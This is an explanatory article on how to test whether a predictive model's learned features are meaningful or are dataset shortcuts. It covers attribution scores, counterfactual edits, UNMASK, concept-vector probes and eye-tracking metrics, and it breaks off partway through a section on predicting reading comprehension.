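# How to check whether an AI model's learned features are meaningful to people or are shortcuts

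## What a learned feature is, and when it is a shortcut

A predictive model is a program that turns an input, such as an X-ray or a recording of eye movements, into an answer, such as a diagnosis. Developers supply many examples with known answers, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit those answers, so nobody writes the rule that connects the input to the answer. The trained model uses some properties of the input and ignores others. A learned feature is a property that the trained model uses or represents.

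Some learned features are ones a specialist would have picked, while others predict the answer only because of an accident in how people gathered the examples. Researchers call the second kind shortcuts. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the standard example. Most photographs of cows show them in pastures and most photographs of camels show them in deserts, so a model can usually tell the two apart by background colour, but it will then mistake a cow on yellow ground for a camel. Shortcuts are hard to find because the model's answers stay correct until it is used on examples that lack the accidental pattern.

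### Named measurements and unnamed patterns

Some features have names before training starts. For example, an eye tracker records where a person looks many times a second, and software condenses the recording into eye-tracking metrics such as fixation duration (how long the eye rests on one spot), saccade length (how far it jumps to the next) and pupil size. A developer can feed a table of these metrics to a model that predicts, say, whether someone has understood a text. A metric in the table is a learned feature only if the trained model's output depends on it.

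Other features have no name at all. A neural network that receives raw pixels or words passes them through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a paper on how networks lose what they learned earlier, defines a feature as a specific pattern in the input that a particular layer encodes. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* then uses a common assumption, that a layer encodes each pattern as a direction, so that the activations are a weighted sum:

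a(x) = f₁(x)·φ₁ + f₂(x)·φ₂ + … + fₙ(x)·φₙ

Here x is the input, φ₁ is the direction that represents the first pattern, and f₁(x) measures how strongly that pattern is present in x. The network doesn't label φ₁, so a researcher has to work out what it represents, either from the inputs that make f₁ large or from how changing f₁ affects the output.

Examining single neurons (the individual numbers in the list) is seldom enough. One neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person, as Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Researchers therefore try to separate the concepts mixed together in the activations, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. They still use the word "feature" loosely. *Causality is Key for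 Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things it can refer to: a neuron, a direction, a dictionary entry, and a component of a circuit (a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour).

Even a cleanly separated feature may mean nothing to a person. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and add that it need not have a natural human description. *Physics Steering* (2025), a study of a network trained on physics data, gives the hypothetical example of a language model feature that has one consistent meaning but is based on complex correlations between tokens (words or pieces of words) that match no human concept. The paper also notes that networks learn a great many features that people can interpret. Each feature therefore has to be checked individually.

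### Core features and shortcuts, formally

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a definition that fits named and unnamed features alike. They split the model's input into a core part and a spurious part. Write y for the right answer. In terms of probabilities, their two conditions are:

In training: P(y | core, spurious) ≠ P(y | core)

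In deployment: P(y | core, spurious) = P(y | core)

P(y | …) is the probability of an answer given whatever follows the bar. The two conditions therefore mean that the spurious part can improve a prediction during training even when the core part is known, but adds nothing once the model is in use. A shortcut is a feature in the spurious part, and shortcut learning happens when a model relies on one. To count as core, a feature must also have a link to the answer that holds both in training and in use. The two conditions don't guarantee this, because they constrain only the spurious part.

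Because of the phrase "given the core part", grass is a shortcut if it adds no information once the animal's shape is known, even if grass and cows still appear together after deployment. The definition also depends on where the model will be used, which the training data alone can't show. A cue can be reliable in the hospital that supplied the training data and useless in another.

Other authors define shortcuts differently. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find no unified formal definition. They describe three traditions, which identify shortcuts by their failure when the data change, their lack of a causal link to the answer, or their fragility under small alterations meant to fool the model. In the 287 papers that Bell and Wang examined, the reasons given for objecting to a correlation were that it fails to generalise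 (44% of papers), is irrelevant to the task (36%), does harm (28%) or is something a human would not use (18%). Some papers gave more than one reason.

The choice of definition can change whether a feature counts as a shortcut. For example, the phase of the moon drives both large tides and bright nights, but the tides don't cause the brightness. The correlation is therefore spurious under a strictly causal definition, even though it is stable enough to predict one from the other. Under the deployment definition, a model that has no access to the moon's phase is not taking a shortcut if it uses this correlation.

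### Why a good test score can hide a shortcut

Developers usually test a model on randomly chosen examples that they held back from training, so the test set contains the same accidental patterns as the training set.

Suppose a team wants to detect an illness from gaze and has 1,000 recordings, half of them from patients. Two clinics made the recordings, each on its own device, and clinic A recorded most of the patients.

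| | Patients | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A's device | 450 | 50 |
| Clinic B's device | 50 | 450 |

A model that uses only the device would output "patient" for every recording from clinic A and "not a patient" for every recording from clinic B. It would be right for 450 patients and 450 others, or 90% of the total, and would also score 90% on a random test set with the same proportions. Suppose a third clinic then installs the model. This clinic has one device and sees patients and others in equal numbers. The model would give everyone there the same answer and be right half the time, which is no better than guessing, despite its 90% test score.

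The test score can also lead a team to choose the wrong model. Suppose a second model uses a real difference in how patients move their eyes and is right 80% of the time in any clinic. It scores ten points lower than the device rule on the random test, so a team that chooses by score rejects the only model that works across clinics. The data already contain evidence of the problem, because the device rule gets all 100 exceptions wrong (the 50 patients at clinic B and the 50 non-patients at clinic A), but an average over 1,000 recordings doesn't show that the errors fall in these two groups.

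A model can pick up on the device even if the table doesn't list it. A tracker that takes 200 samples a second times fixations in steps of 5 milliseconds, while one that takes 50 times them in steps of 20, so the durations can reveal which device was used. *What Shapes Participant Data Quality?* (2026), a review and case study of webcam eye tracking, notes that earlier research has rarely quantified how device configuration affects reliability. One way to avoid the problem is to use the same equipment throughout. For *AutoSIGHT* (2025), a system that grades people's expertise from their eye movements, the researchers recorded every session with the same type of headset in the same conference room, and placed participants to limit the effect of the lighting. This keeps the device from becoming a cue, but it doesn't show how well the system would work with a different headset.

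Real networks behave much like the invented one. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but did no better than guessing when position no longer matched shape. Tests on images with the original layout could not show which rule the network had learned, because at least three rules would have passed: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

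A network learns one rule rather than another partly because that rule is easier to learn. Li and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits whose colour correlated with their class. The network learned the colour rapidly at the start of training, and the digit itself came to dominate only later. A model that relies on a shortcut can keep scoring well until deployment, even if developers test it on a second held-out dataset. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, observe that validation data, which developers use to choose between versions of a model, often contain the same false correlations as the training and test data.

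Tanaka and colleagues measured the gap in a setting where they knew exactly which information was irrelevant. Their models predict which of two optimisation algorithms (programs that search for the lowest point of a mathematical function) will do better on a given function. Both algorithms compare points only by which is lower, not by how much. In a procedure they call the Rubber Ruler Test, the researchers stretched and squeezed the height scale of the test functions without changing the order of any two heights. Both algorithms behaved exactly as before, so the right answers stayed the same, but the model's predictions got much worse. Its R² (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average) fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to features that the stretching cannot alter scored 0.45 both times, so it was worse than the first model on the original functions but better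 on the stretched ones.

### A horse and a hip-fracture model

Researchers often call this kind of failure the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a German schoolteacher, exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans seemed to calculate, read and recognise musical notes, and tapped out his answers with a hoof. A commission found no trickery in 1904, and the psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran controlled tests.

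Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that the horse Hans answered 90 to 100% of questions correctly when the questioner knew the answer, and at most 10% when the questioner did not. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 89% of 56 tests when he could see the questioner and in 6% of 35 when he could not. He was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made unintentionally when he reached the right number of taps. People who watched Pfungst work with Hans without knowing what to look for never noticed the jerk.

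Tests with smaller blinders had nearly led to the opposite conclusion. Hans strained to see round them, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could be sure whether he had succeeded. He answered correctly in 72% of those 39. Von Osten counted them as tests without sight, which made it look as if the horse needed no visual cue. When an experimenter only partly removes a cue, the subject may still be using it, so the cue can wrongly appear not to matter.

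In a similar medical case, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a network on 17,587 hip X-rays from a New York hospital system. The network detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with a fracture gets a higher score than one without, so 0.5 is chance. They could also predict which model of scanner took each X-ray from the same image data, with an AUC of 1.00.

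To find out what the fracture score depended on, the team built new test sets that paired each X-ray with a fracture with one without, from a patient with a similar background. Matching on age and sex hardly changed the result (0.76). Matching on all the patient variables, including pain and recent falls, lowered it to 0.67. Also matching on hospital variables, such as the scanner, department and order priority, lowered it to 0.52, which is indistinguishable from chance.

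The last step of the experiment balanced many variables together, including scanner type, so the result implicates the group without showing which of them the model relied on. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) therefore oversimplifies slightly in describing the model as one that relied on scanner type. Not every hip-fracture model works this way. When Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on another team's model, with fewer variables to match on, its AUC stayed at 0.99. That model first cropped each X-ray to the hip joint, which may have removed some of the irrelevant cues.

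### Three questions about a feature

Pfungst's work on Hans answered three separate questions, and a check on a model has to answer the same ones.

Blinders showed that the horse Clever Hans depended on seeing his questioner. The usual tools for testing whether a model depends on a feature are ablation, which means switching the feature off to see what changes, and attribution scores, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction.

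A feature is recognisable if people can locate it or describe it correctly on inputs they have not seen. The head jerk was recognisable to Pfungst, who had trained himself to see it, but not to ordinary spectators.

One test is whether the feature is relevant to the task. A jerk of the questioner's head has nothing to do with arithmetic, and we know this because we know what arithmetic is. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a hospital tag on a hand X-ray, where the tag has no clinical bearing on the patient's age. They say that judging relevance ultimately takes expertise in the subject. In their own experiments, they avoided this difficulty by using planted shortcuts, which are false cues they deliberately added to the training images, so they knew in advance which cues were irrelevant.

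The last two questions are the easiest to confuse, because a feature that people understand feels legitimate and a strange one feels suspect. But the answers vary independently:

| | Core feature | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| People can recognise it | The break in the bone on a hip X-ray | A hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray |
| People cannot recognise it | An unfamiliar biomarker (a measurable sign of disease) whose link to the illness holds in new hospitals | A fine pixel pattern, nearly invisible to the eye, that one scanner leaves on its images |

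The tag is a shortcut even though anyone can recognize it. The biomarker is harder for a reviewer to judge, because a rule against unfamiliar features would exclude it. Geirhos and colleagues note that in medicine the aim may be to improve on human performance, in which case it is wrong to judge a model by whether it decides the way people do. A feature in any of the four cells matters only if the model depends on it, so a tag that appears in every image but doesn't affect the output is harmless.

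Whether a model should use a feature can also depend on who reads its output. A fracture model that works alone may benefit from detecting signs of a patient's age in the X-ray, because older people break their hips more often. But Badgeley and colleagues point out that a radiologist already knows the patient's age and symptoms. If she combines them with a score that already reflects them without her knowing, she counts the same evidence twice.

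## Testing whether the model depends on a feature

Developers can run a trained model on the same input as often as they like, changing one property each time, and compare the outputs. They often begin with attribution scores, which rank all the features at once, and then change the features they suspect are shortcuts one at a time.

### Attribution scores

For a table of named measurements, a common attribution score is permutation importance. Suppose each row of the table is a recording and each column is an eye-tracking metric. A developer measures how well the model predicts the answers, shuffles one column so that each person gets someone else's value, and measures again. The importance of column j is the loss of performance:

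Iⱼ = S(original table) − average of S(table with column j shuffled)

S is any score that rises as predictions improve, such as accuracy or R², and the average is over several random shuffles. If shuffling fixation duration lowers accuracy from 85% to 70%, the importance of fixation duration is 15 percentage points. Shuffling keeps the column's values but breaks their link to the answer and to the other columns.

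*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced another widely used score, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which gives each feature a value for a single prediction. The calculation starts from the model's average output, reveals an input's features one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. The size of each change depends on which features have already been revealed, so SHAP averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

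For example, suppose a model predicts the probability that a reader has understood a text, and its average output is 0.30. For one reader, revealing fixation duration alone raises the output to 0.50, revealing pupil size alone raises it to 0.40, and revealing both raises it to 0.70. Fixation duration adds 0.20 if it is revealed first and 0.30 if it is revealed second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.25. Pupil size adds 0.10 if it is first and 0.20 if it is second, so its SHAP value is 0.15. The two values sum to 0.40, the difference between this reader's 0.70 and the average of 0.30.

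A model usually can't run with missing values, so SHAP has to fill in the features it has not yet revealed, commonly with values from other rows of the table. Like shuffling, this combines values from different people.

### Why correlated features mislead

People with longer fixations usually make fewer of them per minute, so fixation length and fixation rate carry much of the same information. This kind of overlap between eye-tracking metrics can make an important feature look unimportant. *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* (2026), a mathematics paper that uses permutation importance, notes that shuffling one of two closely correlated features may barely hurt the score, because the model can get similar information from the other.

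Suppose ten columns are identical, the right answer equals their shared value, and the model predicts the average of the ten, so its R² is 1. Shuffling one column lowers R² only to 0.98, so a developer who tests the columns one at a time would conclude that each hardly matters. Shuffling all ten together, in the same order, lowers R² to −1, which is much worse than always guessing the average answer. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that, for linear models with standardised features, permutation importance is proportional to the square of a feature's weight. Spreading one weight evenly over ten columns therefore gives each column a hundredth of the importance that a single column would have.

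SHAP-style averaging is less severe. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that averaging over all orders splits shared information among the correlated features, so each of the ten identical columns would get about a tenth of the credit. But a shortcut that leaks into ten columns, as the type of eye tracker might, could still rank below a single genuine feature.

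Correlation can also make a feature look too important. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, point out that shuffling can produce impossible rows, such as children who are retired. The model's output for these rows is unreliable because the training data contained nothing like them. A large change in the output may therefore be poor evidence of how the model treats real people. They add that SHAP has the same problem. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* concludes that such rows cause the excessive importance of correlated features in random forests and neural networks.

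One remedy is to shuffle values only among rows that are similar in the other columns. According to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), this avoids much of the problem but can substantially underestimate the importance of highly correlated features, because their values vary little among such similar rows. The equivalent remedy for SHAP is to fill in hidden features with values that fit the visible ones, but this can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) gives an example with two correlated features, only one of which the model used. The unused feature had an importance of 1.28 with this method, and exactly 0 when hidden values were taken from other rows whether or not they fit the visible ones. The second method is therefore better for finding out what a model depends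 on, but a team using it should check that the substituted values haven't created absurd inputs.

Rankings of correlated features can also change when a team retrains the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of them. In their example, a credit model uses annual income and the debt-to-income ratio. If a team trains the model 20 times and changes only the random starting point, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half.

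Two features can be so alike that equally good models rank them in opposite orders, and then no single ranking agrees with both models. Caraker and colleagues prove, and have checked by computer, that no method can avoid the resulting trade-off. A ranking that is always true to the model must change from one training run to the next, and a ranking that never changes must sometimes leave the two features tied. They recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models, which gives a stable ranking with ties. That average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, so a team checking the one model it will deploy still needs that model's own scores, and has to recompute them after retraining.

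Attribution scores can be uninformative even when features are uncorrelated. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, under a family of methods that includes SHAP, two models can receive the same score for a feature even if raising it slightly would raise one model's output and lower the other's. Someone who has only the score can only guess which model is which, but changing the feature slightly and rerunning both models would show it.

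### Changing the feature directly

Besides ablation, developers can use a counterfactual, a copy of the input with only one property changed. To test whether a model uses a hospital's tag on an X-ray, a developer could cover the tag with a grey patch (ablation) or replace it with another hospital's tag (a counterfactual). If the original and edited images differ only in the tag, any difference in the output must come from the tag.

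Shuffling a column also changes a feature, but the resulting score combines thousands of comparisons, some on impossible inputs. A counterfactual produces a pair of inputs that anyone can inspect, and it shows the direction and size of the effect. The impossibility theorems show that a score can obscure both.

Covering the tag with a grey patch can mislead, because the training images never contained such a patch and the model may react to it rather than to the missing tag. The developer can check for this by putting the same patch on a part of the image that shouldn't affect the output. If the scanner's texture identifies the hospital just as reliably as the tag, the output may not change when only the tag is removed, so the developer has to remove both cues together.

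Delzer and Bender describe counterfactual explainers, programs that look for the smallest change to an input that would flip the model's decision. Comparing the altered input with the original can reveal a feature that nobody thought to test.

An edit should leave the right answer unchanged. Whether it does is usually a matter of judgement, but in the Rubber Ruler Test, Tanaka and colleagues could check by rerunning both optimisation algorithms on all 240 stretched functions. The stretching changed only 23 of the model's 59 input features, so the model's R² fell steeply because it relied on those 23, even though the 36 stable features were also available to it.

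When Tanaka and colleagues computed the features from the order of the heights alone, R² was 0.66 before and after stretching. Adding these features to the original ones didn't make the model robust to stretching. The model with both sets did about as well as the original model on the original functions, but its R² fell to at most 0.25 on the stretched ones.

The test works this cleanly only for algorithms that use just the order of the heights. Two other algorithms in the study used the heights themselves, so stretching changed the right answers. A drop in R² could then mean either that the model had learned a shortcut or that it had failed to track the change. The main result also comes from a single pair of algorithms. When the researchers accounted for chance in the selection of test functions, the comparison between the full model and the one with only stable features became inconclusive.

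### UNMASK: from a correlation to a verdict

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) combine screening and counterfactuals in an automatic procedure for text classifiers. In their main task, a model is given two sentences and must decide whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two older and fairly small language models. Earlier research had identified shortcuts that these models use on this task, which gave the researchers known examples to check their results against.

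First, GPT-4o, a large language model, reads training examples without their labels and proposes textual cues, such as a negation in the second sentence. It writes each cue as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. UNMASK then repairs faulty code, merges duplicates, and keeps the cues that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. Ten cues remained from 625 proposals.

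These ten cues correlate with labels in the data, but the model may not use them. Examples where the cue and the label agree can't show whether it does, because a model that uses the cue and one that understands the sentences would give the same answer. UNMASK selects training examples where the cue is present but the label contradicts it. It counts how often the model still gives the answer the cue suggests, and compares this with the rate in examples without the cue.

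Suppose negation suggests "contradiction". In an invented case, 200 sentence pairs contain a negation but are not contradictions, and the model wrongly calls 60 of them contradictions (30%). Among 1,000 pairs that have no negation and are not contradictions either, it makes the same mistake 100 times (10%). A two-proportion z-test measures whether chance could explain the gap:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

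Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p is the rate in both groups combined (160 out of 1,200, or 0.133). The top of the fraction is 0.20 and the bottom is about 0.026, so z is about 7.6. UNMASK uses a cut-off of 2.33, which z would exceed only about 1% of the time if negation made no difference.

Even a z of 7.6 doesn't prove that the negation caused the mistakes, because sentences with negations may also be longer or differ in some other way that affects the model. In the last step, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the cue while keeping the right answer the same. For instance, "The museum is open every day" contradicts "The museum is not open on Mondays", and it still does if the second sentence becomes "The museum is closed on Mondays". The code that detects the cue is run again to confirm that the cue is gone, and a different language model checks that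 the answer still holds. UNMASK counts the cue as used if the edits lower the model's probability for the answer the cue suggests by more than 3 percentage points on average, and if a paired t-test (which compares each example with its edited copy) shows that the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

All ten cues passed the z-test on both models, so only the edits separated the cues that a model used from the rest. The edits confirmed nine cues on BERT and six on RoBERTa. The table lists five of the ten cues to show the range of results. The odds ratio is how many times higher the odds of a label are when the cue is present.

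| Cue | Suggested answer | Odds ratio | Change after removal (points) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both models use it |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both models use it |
| The second sentence contains a negation | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both models use it |
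| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first sentence, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Only BERT uses it |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither model uses it |

The cue with the strongest correlation in the data was the only one that UNMASK rejected for both models, but the evidence for rejecting it is weak. The cue is rare, so the test had only 27 edited examples. The average drop of 7.4 points was also larger than for two cues that passed on BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. They think it more likely that the models don't use the cue, but the data can't rule out that the test missed a shortcut.

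They also ran UNMASK on BERT models that judge whether film reviews are positive or negative. The cues were words such as "terrible" and "superb", with an average odds ratio of about 5. The edits confirmed none of the cues that had enough examples to test, five in one dataset and eight in the other. This is the right result, because words of praise and blame are legitimate evidence of whether a review is positive or negative. An edit that removes "terrible" but keeps the review negative leaves the model plenty of other evidence that the review is negative.

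On a third task, detecting toxic online comments, the edits confirmed that both models depended on all ten cues. Six of the ten contained words for religious, racial or other groups, and removing the words for religious groups lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by about 43 percentage points. The largest drop, about 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so a person still has to decide which of the ten cues are shortcuts.

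UNMASK's verdicts depend on the quality of its edits. A graduate-level reviewer examined 100 edits and found that 98 had removed the cue and 94 had left the correct answer unchanged. The failures were subtle, such as softening "never" to "rarely", but they matter because a model that relies on the sentence's meaning should change its output when that meaning changes. When cues occur together, UNMASK removes them in one edit, so the measured drop is an upper limit on what each cue contributes. It can test only cues that someone can write as a line of code, which excludes topic and style.

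### Concept vectors and their false positives

This difficulty is worse for images, since no simple line of code can detect whether a picture contains a horse. Researchers therefore use concept vectors. They collect images with and without horses, record the network's activations at one layer, and train a linear classifier, often called a probe, to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points towards the horse side.

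TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), a method from 2018, uses the vector to test dependence. It checks whether a small step along v would raise the model's output for some class k:

Sₖ(x) = ∇hₖ(a(x)) · v

Here a(x) stands for the activations that image x produces, and hₖ for the rest of the network, which turns activations into a probability for class k. The gradient ∇hₖ points in the direction that raises this probability fastest, so Sₖ(x) is positive if moving the activations towards the concept raises the probability. The TCAV score is the share of images for which Sₖ(x) is positive. An irrelevant concept should score about 50%. The score doesn't measure the size of each effect, so many tiny effects can produce a high score.

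Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, computed TCAV scores for the concept "dog" in a standard image-recognition network. Moving the network's activations towards "dog" raised the probability of dog breeds about 70% of the time, while the figure for most other classes was close to 50%. But several of the network's late layers showed no clear peak for dogs, so the result depends on which layer a researcher tests.

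Interpreting a TCAV score also requires assuming that the vector represents the concept it is named after. Researchers usually check this by testing how accurately the probe recognises the concept in new images. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed that a probe can pass this test by using things that tend to appear alongside the concept rather than the concept itself.

The researchers built deliberately misaligned vectors for 148 concepts. For each concept, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without. They ran it on further images without the concept and collected 50 that it wrongly accepted. For "horse", these could be empty pastures. Finally, they trained a new probe to separate the wrongly accepted images from ordinary images without the concept. The new probe for "horse" was trained on no images of horses, so it could learn only what the mistakes had in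 common.

On balanced test sets, where guessing gives 50%, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time on average and the misaligned ones 74%. The two kinds of vector also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two concepts that share a setting, had a similarity of only 0.44.

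In another test, the researchers replaced the background of each test image with a random one. The ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 0.829 to 0.551, barely above chance. The composites' artificial look could explain part of this drop, but the accuracy of probes trained with outlines of the objects fell only from 0.633 to 0.590, which suggests that much of the ordinary probes' accuracy came from the background. Visualisations also supported this, showing that the vector for "car" responded to roads and vegetation, and the one for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky appears there.

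A TCAV test can give a false positive if the vector for "car" also encodes roads. A high score may then mean that the model uses cars, or that it uses roads. A team could approve a model for using a sensible concept when it relies on the background. Probe accuracy won't reveal the mistake, so the team has to test the vector itself on examples that separate the concept from its usual surroundings, such as cars away from roads and roads without cars.

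### Cues that nobody has listed

A person has to name a concept before building a vector for it, so shortcuts that no one suspects go untested. Two methods from 2026 try to find these shortcuts from the model's behaviour.

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) look for sounds that recur in the parts of recordings that most affect the model's output. They divide each recording into 0.1-second segments, mask different segments to see how the output changes, and keep the most important 10%. Six audio-language models describe what remains. A text model then condenses the descriptions of 30 recordings into five concepts for each class, and the researchers keep a concept only if at least three of the six models support it.

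To test the method, they paired five target sounds with sounds that often accompany them: applause with laughter, birds with wind, cars with male speech, liquid with female speech, and dogs with clocks. For each pair, they trained one model on target recordings that all contained the accompanying sound and another on target recordings without it. They then checked which models had learned the shortcut by measuring recall, the share of recordings a model classifies correctly, averaged over target and other sounds. When the accompanying sound was missing, recall fell significantly for four of the five pairs. For liquid, it fell from 0.847 to 0.579. The dog model did equally well without clocks, so it served as a control.

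The method clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts: laughter, male speech and speaking. It described wind only as "continuous sound", which a reviewer could identify as wind by listening to the recordings. It didn't report clocks for the dog model, although the dog recordings contained them. That is better evidence than the absence of laughter from the clean applause model's concepts, because that model's dataset contained no laughter.

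Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but they counted only the sounds they had paired on purpose. For the clean applause model, the method also listed "explosion", "beep" and "crowd noise". "Explosion" was a mistaken description of applause, and "beep" probably came from music that the masking had cut short. The crowd noise was real, since 21 of the 30 recordings had crowd-related labels, and it could be a shortcut the researchers hadn't planned. A reviewer who doesn't know the answer in advance would have to investigate all three.

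*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) starts from the model's mistakes. One of its tests uses Waterbirds, a dataset in which 95% of the training images show waterbirds against water and landbirds against land. If the model fails to recognize a waterbird in a forest, the reason is probably the missing water, since the bird is visible. If it mistakes a landbird on a lake for a waterbird, the lake probably caused the error.

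To turn this idea into a test, the researchers cut images into patches and decompose the network's activations into about ten concept vectors per class, without naming them. For each misclassified image, they calculate how the activations would have to change to correct the answer, take one step in that direction, and record which concepts switch on or off. The bias score of a concept is:

bias score = ½ × (net share of misses where it switches on + net share of false alarms where it switches off)

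"Net" means that changes in the opposite direction are subtracted from the total. If a water concept switches on in 70% of missed waterbirds and off in 50% of false alarms, its score is 0.60. Vitry and colleagues flag any concept that scores above 0.55. On Waterbirds, the flagged concepts were mostly background. In the patches that activated them most strongly, an average of over 80% of the pixels were outside the bird.

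They then removed the flagged concepts from the activations to see whether the model had depended on them. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, rose from 45.9% to 63.8%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts left it at 43.7%, so the gain came from the particular concepts that the method had flagged. (Whether to use such suppression as a repair is a separate matter.)

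The results are less clear on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond hair is correlated with being female. Removing the flagged concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%. Removing random concepts gave 45.4%, but with an uncertainty of 17.9 points, so the gain from removing the flagged ones could be due to chance. The flagged concepts were only weakly related to gender and seemed to capture the shape and length of hair. Gender shows in many parts of a face, which makes it hard for a method that works on small patches to represent it as one concept. Delzer and Bender found a similar weakness in SpRAy, an older method that groups saliency maps to reveal a model's different strategies. SpRAy worked poorly on complex features and on datasets in which very few examples break the false pattern.

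The gradient method also needs plenty of the model's mistakes to analyse. If the held-out images include no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water, a model that relies on the background may make very few. Vitry and colleagues suggest collecting images from new settings or designing difficult ones, which again requires someone to guess where the model might fail.

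## Testing whether eye-tracking metrics measure what their names suggest

The name of an eye-tracking metric can mislead, just as the label "car" can mislead when a concept vector partly encodes roads. "Fixation duration" accurately describes what the eye did, but developers often use it as evidence of something nobody can observe directly, such as how well a person understood a text. Psychologists call such a quality a construct, and a measurement has construct validity if it reflects the construct it is meant to measure. Ablation and attribution scores can show that a model depends on fixation duration, but not that fixation duration reflects comprehension.

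### How raw gaze becomes a prediction

Each sample in an eye-tracking recording has a time, a gaze position on the screen and usually a pupil diameter. Software removes blinks and invalid samples, then sorts the rest into fixations and saccades. A common method compares the speed of the gaze with a threshold, such as 30 degrees of visual angle per second. If the tracker takes 1,000 samples a second and the gaze moves 0.01 degrees between two samples, its speed is 10 degrees per second, so the software counts the sample as part of a fixation. A movement of 0.2 degrees gives a speed of 200 degrees per second, so the sample counts as part of a saccade.

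If a team raises the threshold for detecting saccades, the software misses some small ones and joins the fixations on either side into one long fixation. Two teams that use different thresholds can therefore calculate different average fixation durations from the same recording.

Researchers then summarise the fixations and saccades. For reading, *Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements* (Shubi, Meiri and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels of detail: averages over the whole text, totals for each word, and the full sequence of fixations. For pupil size, researchers often subtract each person's resting pupil size from later measurements.

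Finally, developers train a model to predict a label from these numbers. The label is also only a stand-in for the construct. It may be the answer to a multiple-choice question for comprehension, a person's own rating for workload, a professional qualification for expertise, or a diagnosis for disease. For example, a reader who understood nothing still has a one-in-four chance of guessing the right answer to a question with four options.

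A metric can also predict the label for reasons unrelated to the construct. People look longer at rare, long or unexpected words, so a metric may reflect the text. Pupils narrow in brighter light, so a brighter screen can be mistaken for a drop in mental effort. The tracker can also affect the measured durations, as in the example of the two clinics. People's looking habits differ enough that researchers have identified individuals by their eye movements.

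Four checks help to separate the construct from these other causes:

- Compare the model with one that receives no gaze data, such as a model that sees only the text or only the total reading time.
- Test the model on new people, on new material, and on both at once.
- Remove whole groups of gaze features and see how much the predictions suffer.
- Compare the direction of each feature's effect with what scientists already know about the construct.

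### Predicting comprehension without an eye tracker

Shubi and colleagues used recordings of 360 adults reading newspaper articles in English, their first language. After each paragraph, the reader answered a multiple-choice question about it without being able to look back. Half the readers saw the question before the paragraph (information seeking) and half did not (ordinary reading). The models used a person's eye movements over one paragraph to predict whether that person would answer correctly.

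In ordinary reading, people answered correctly 81% of the time, so a model that always outputs "correct" would be right 81% of the time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of right answers the model identifies + share of wrong answers it identifies)

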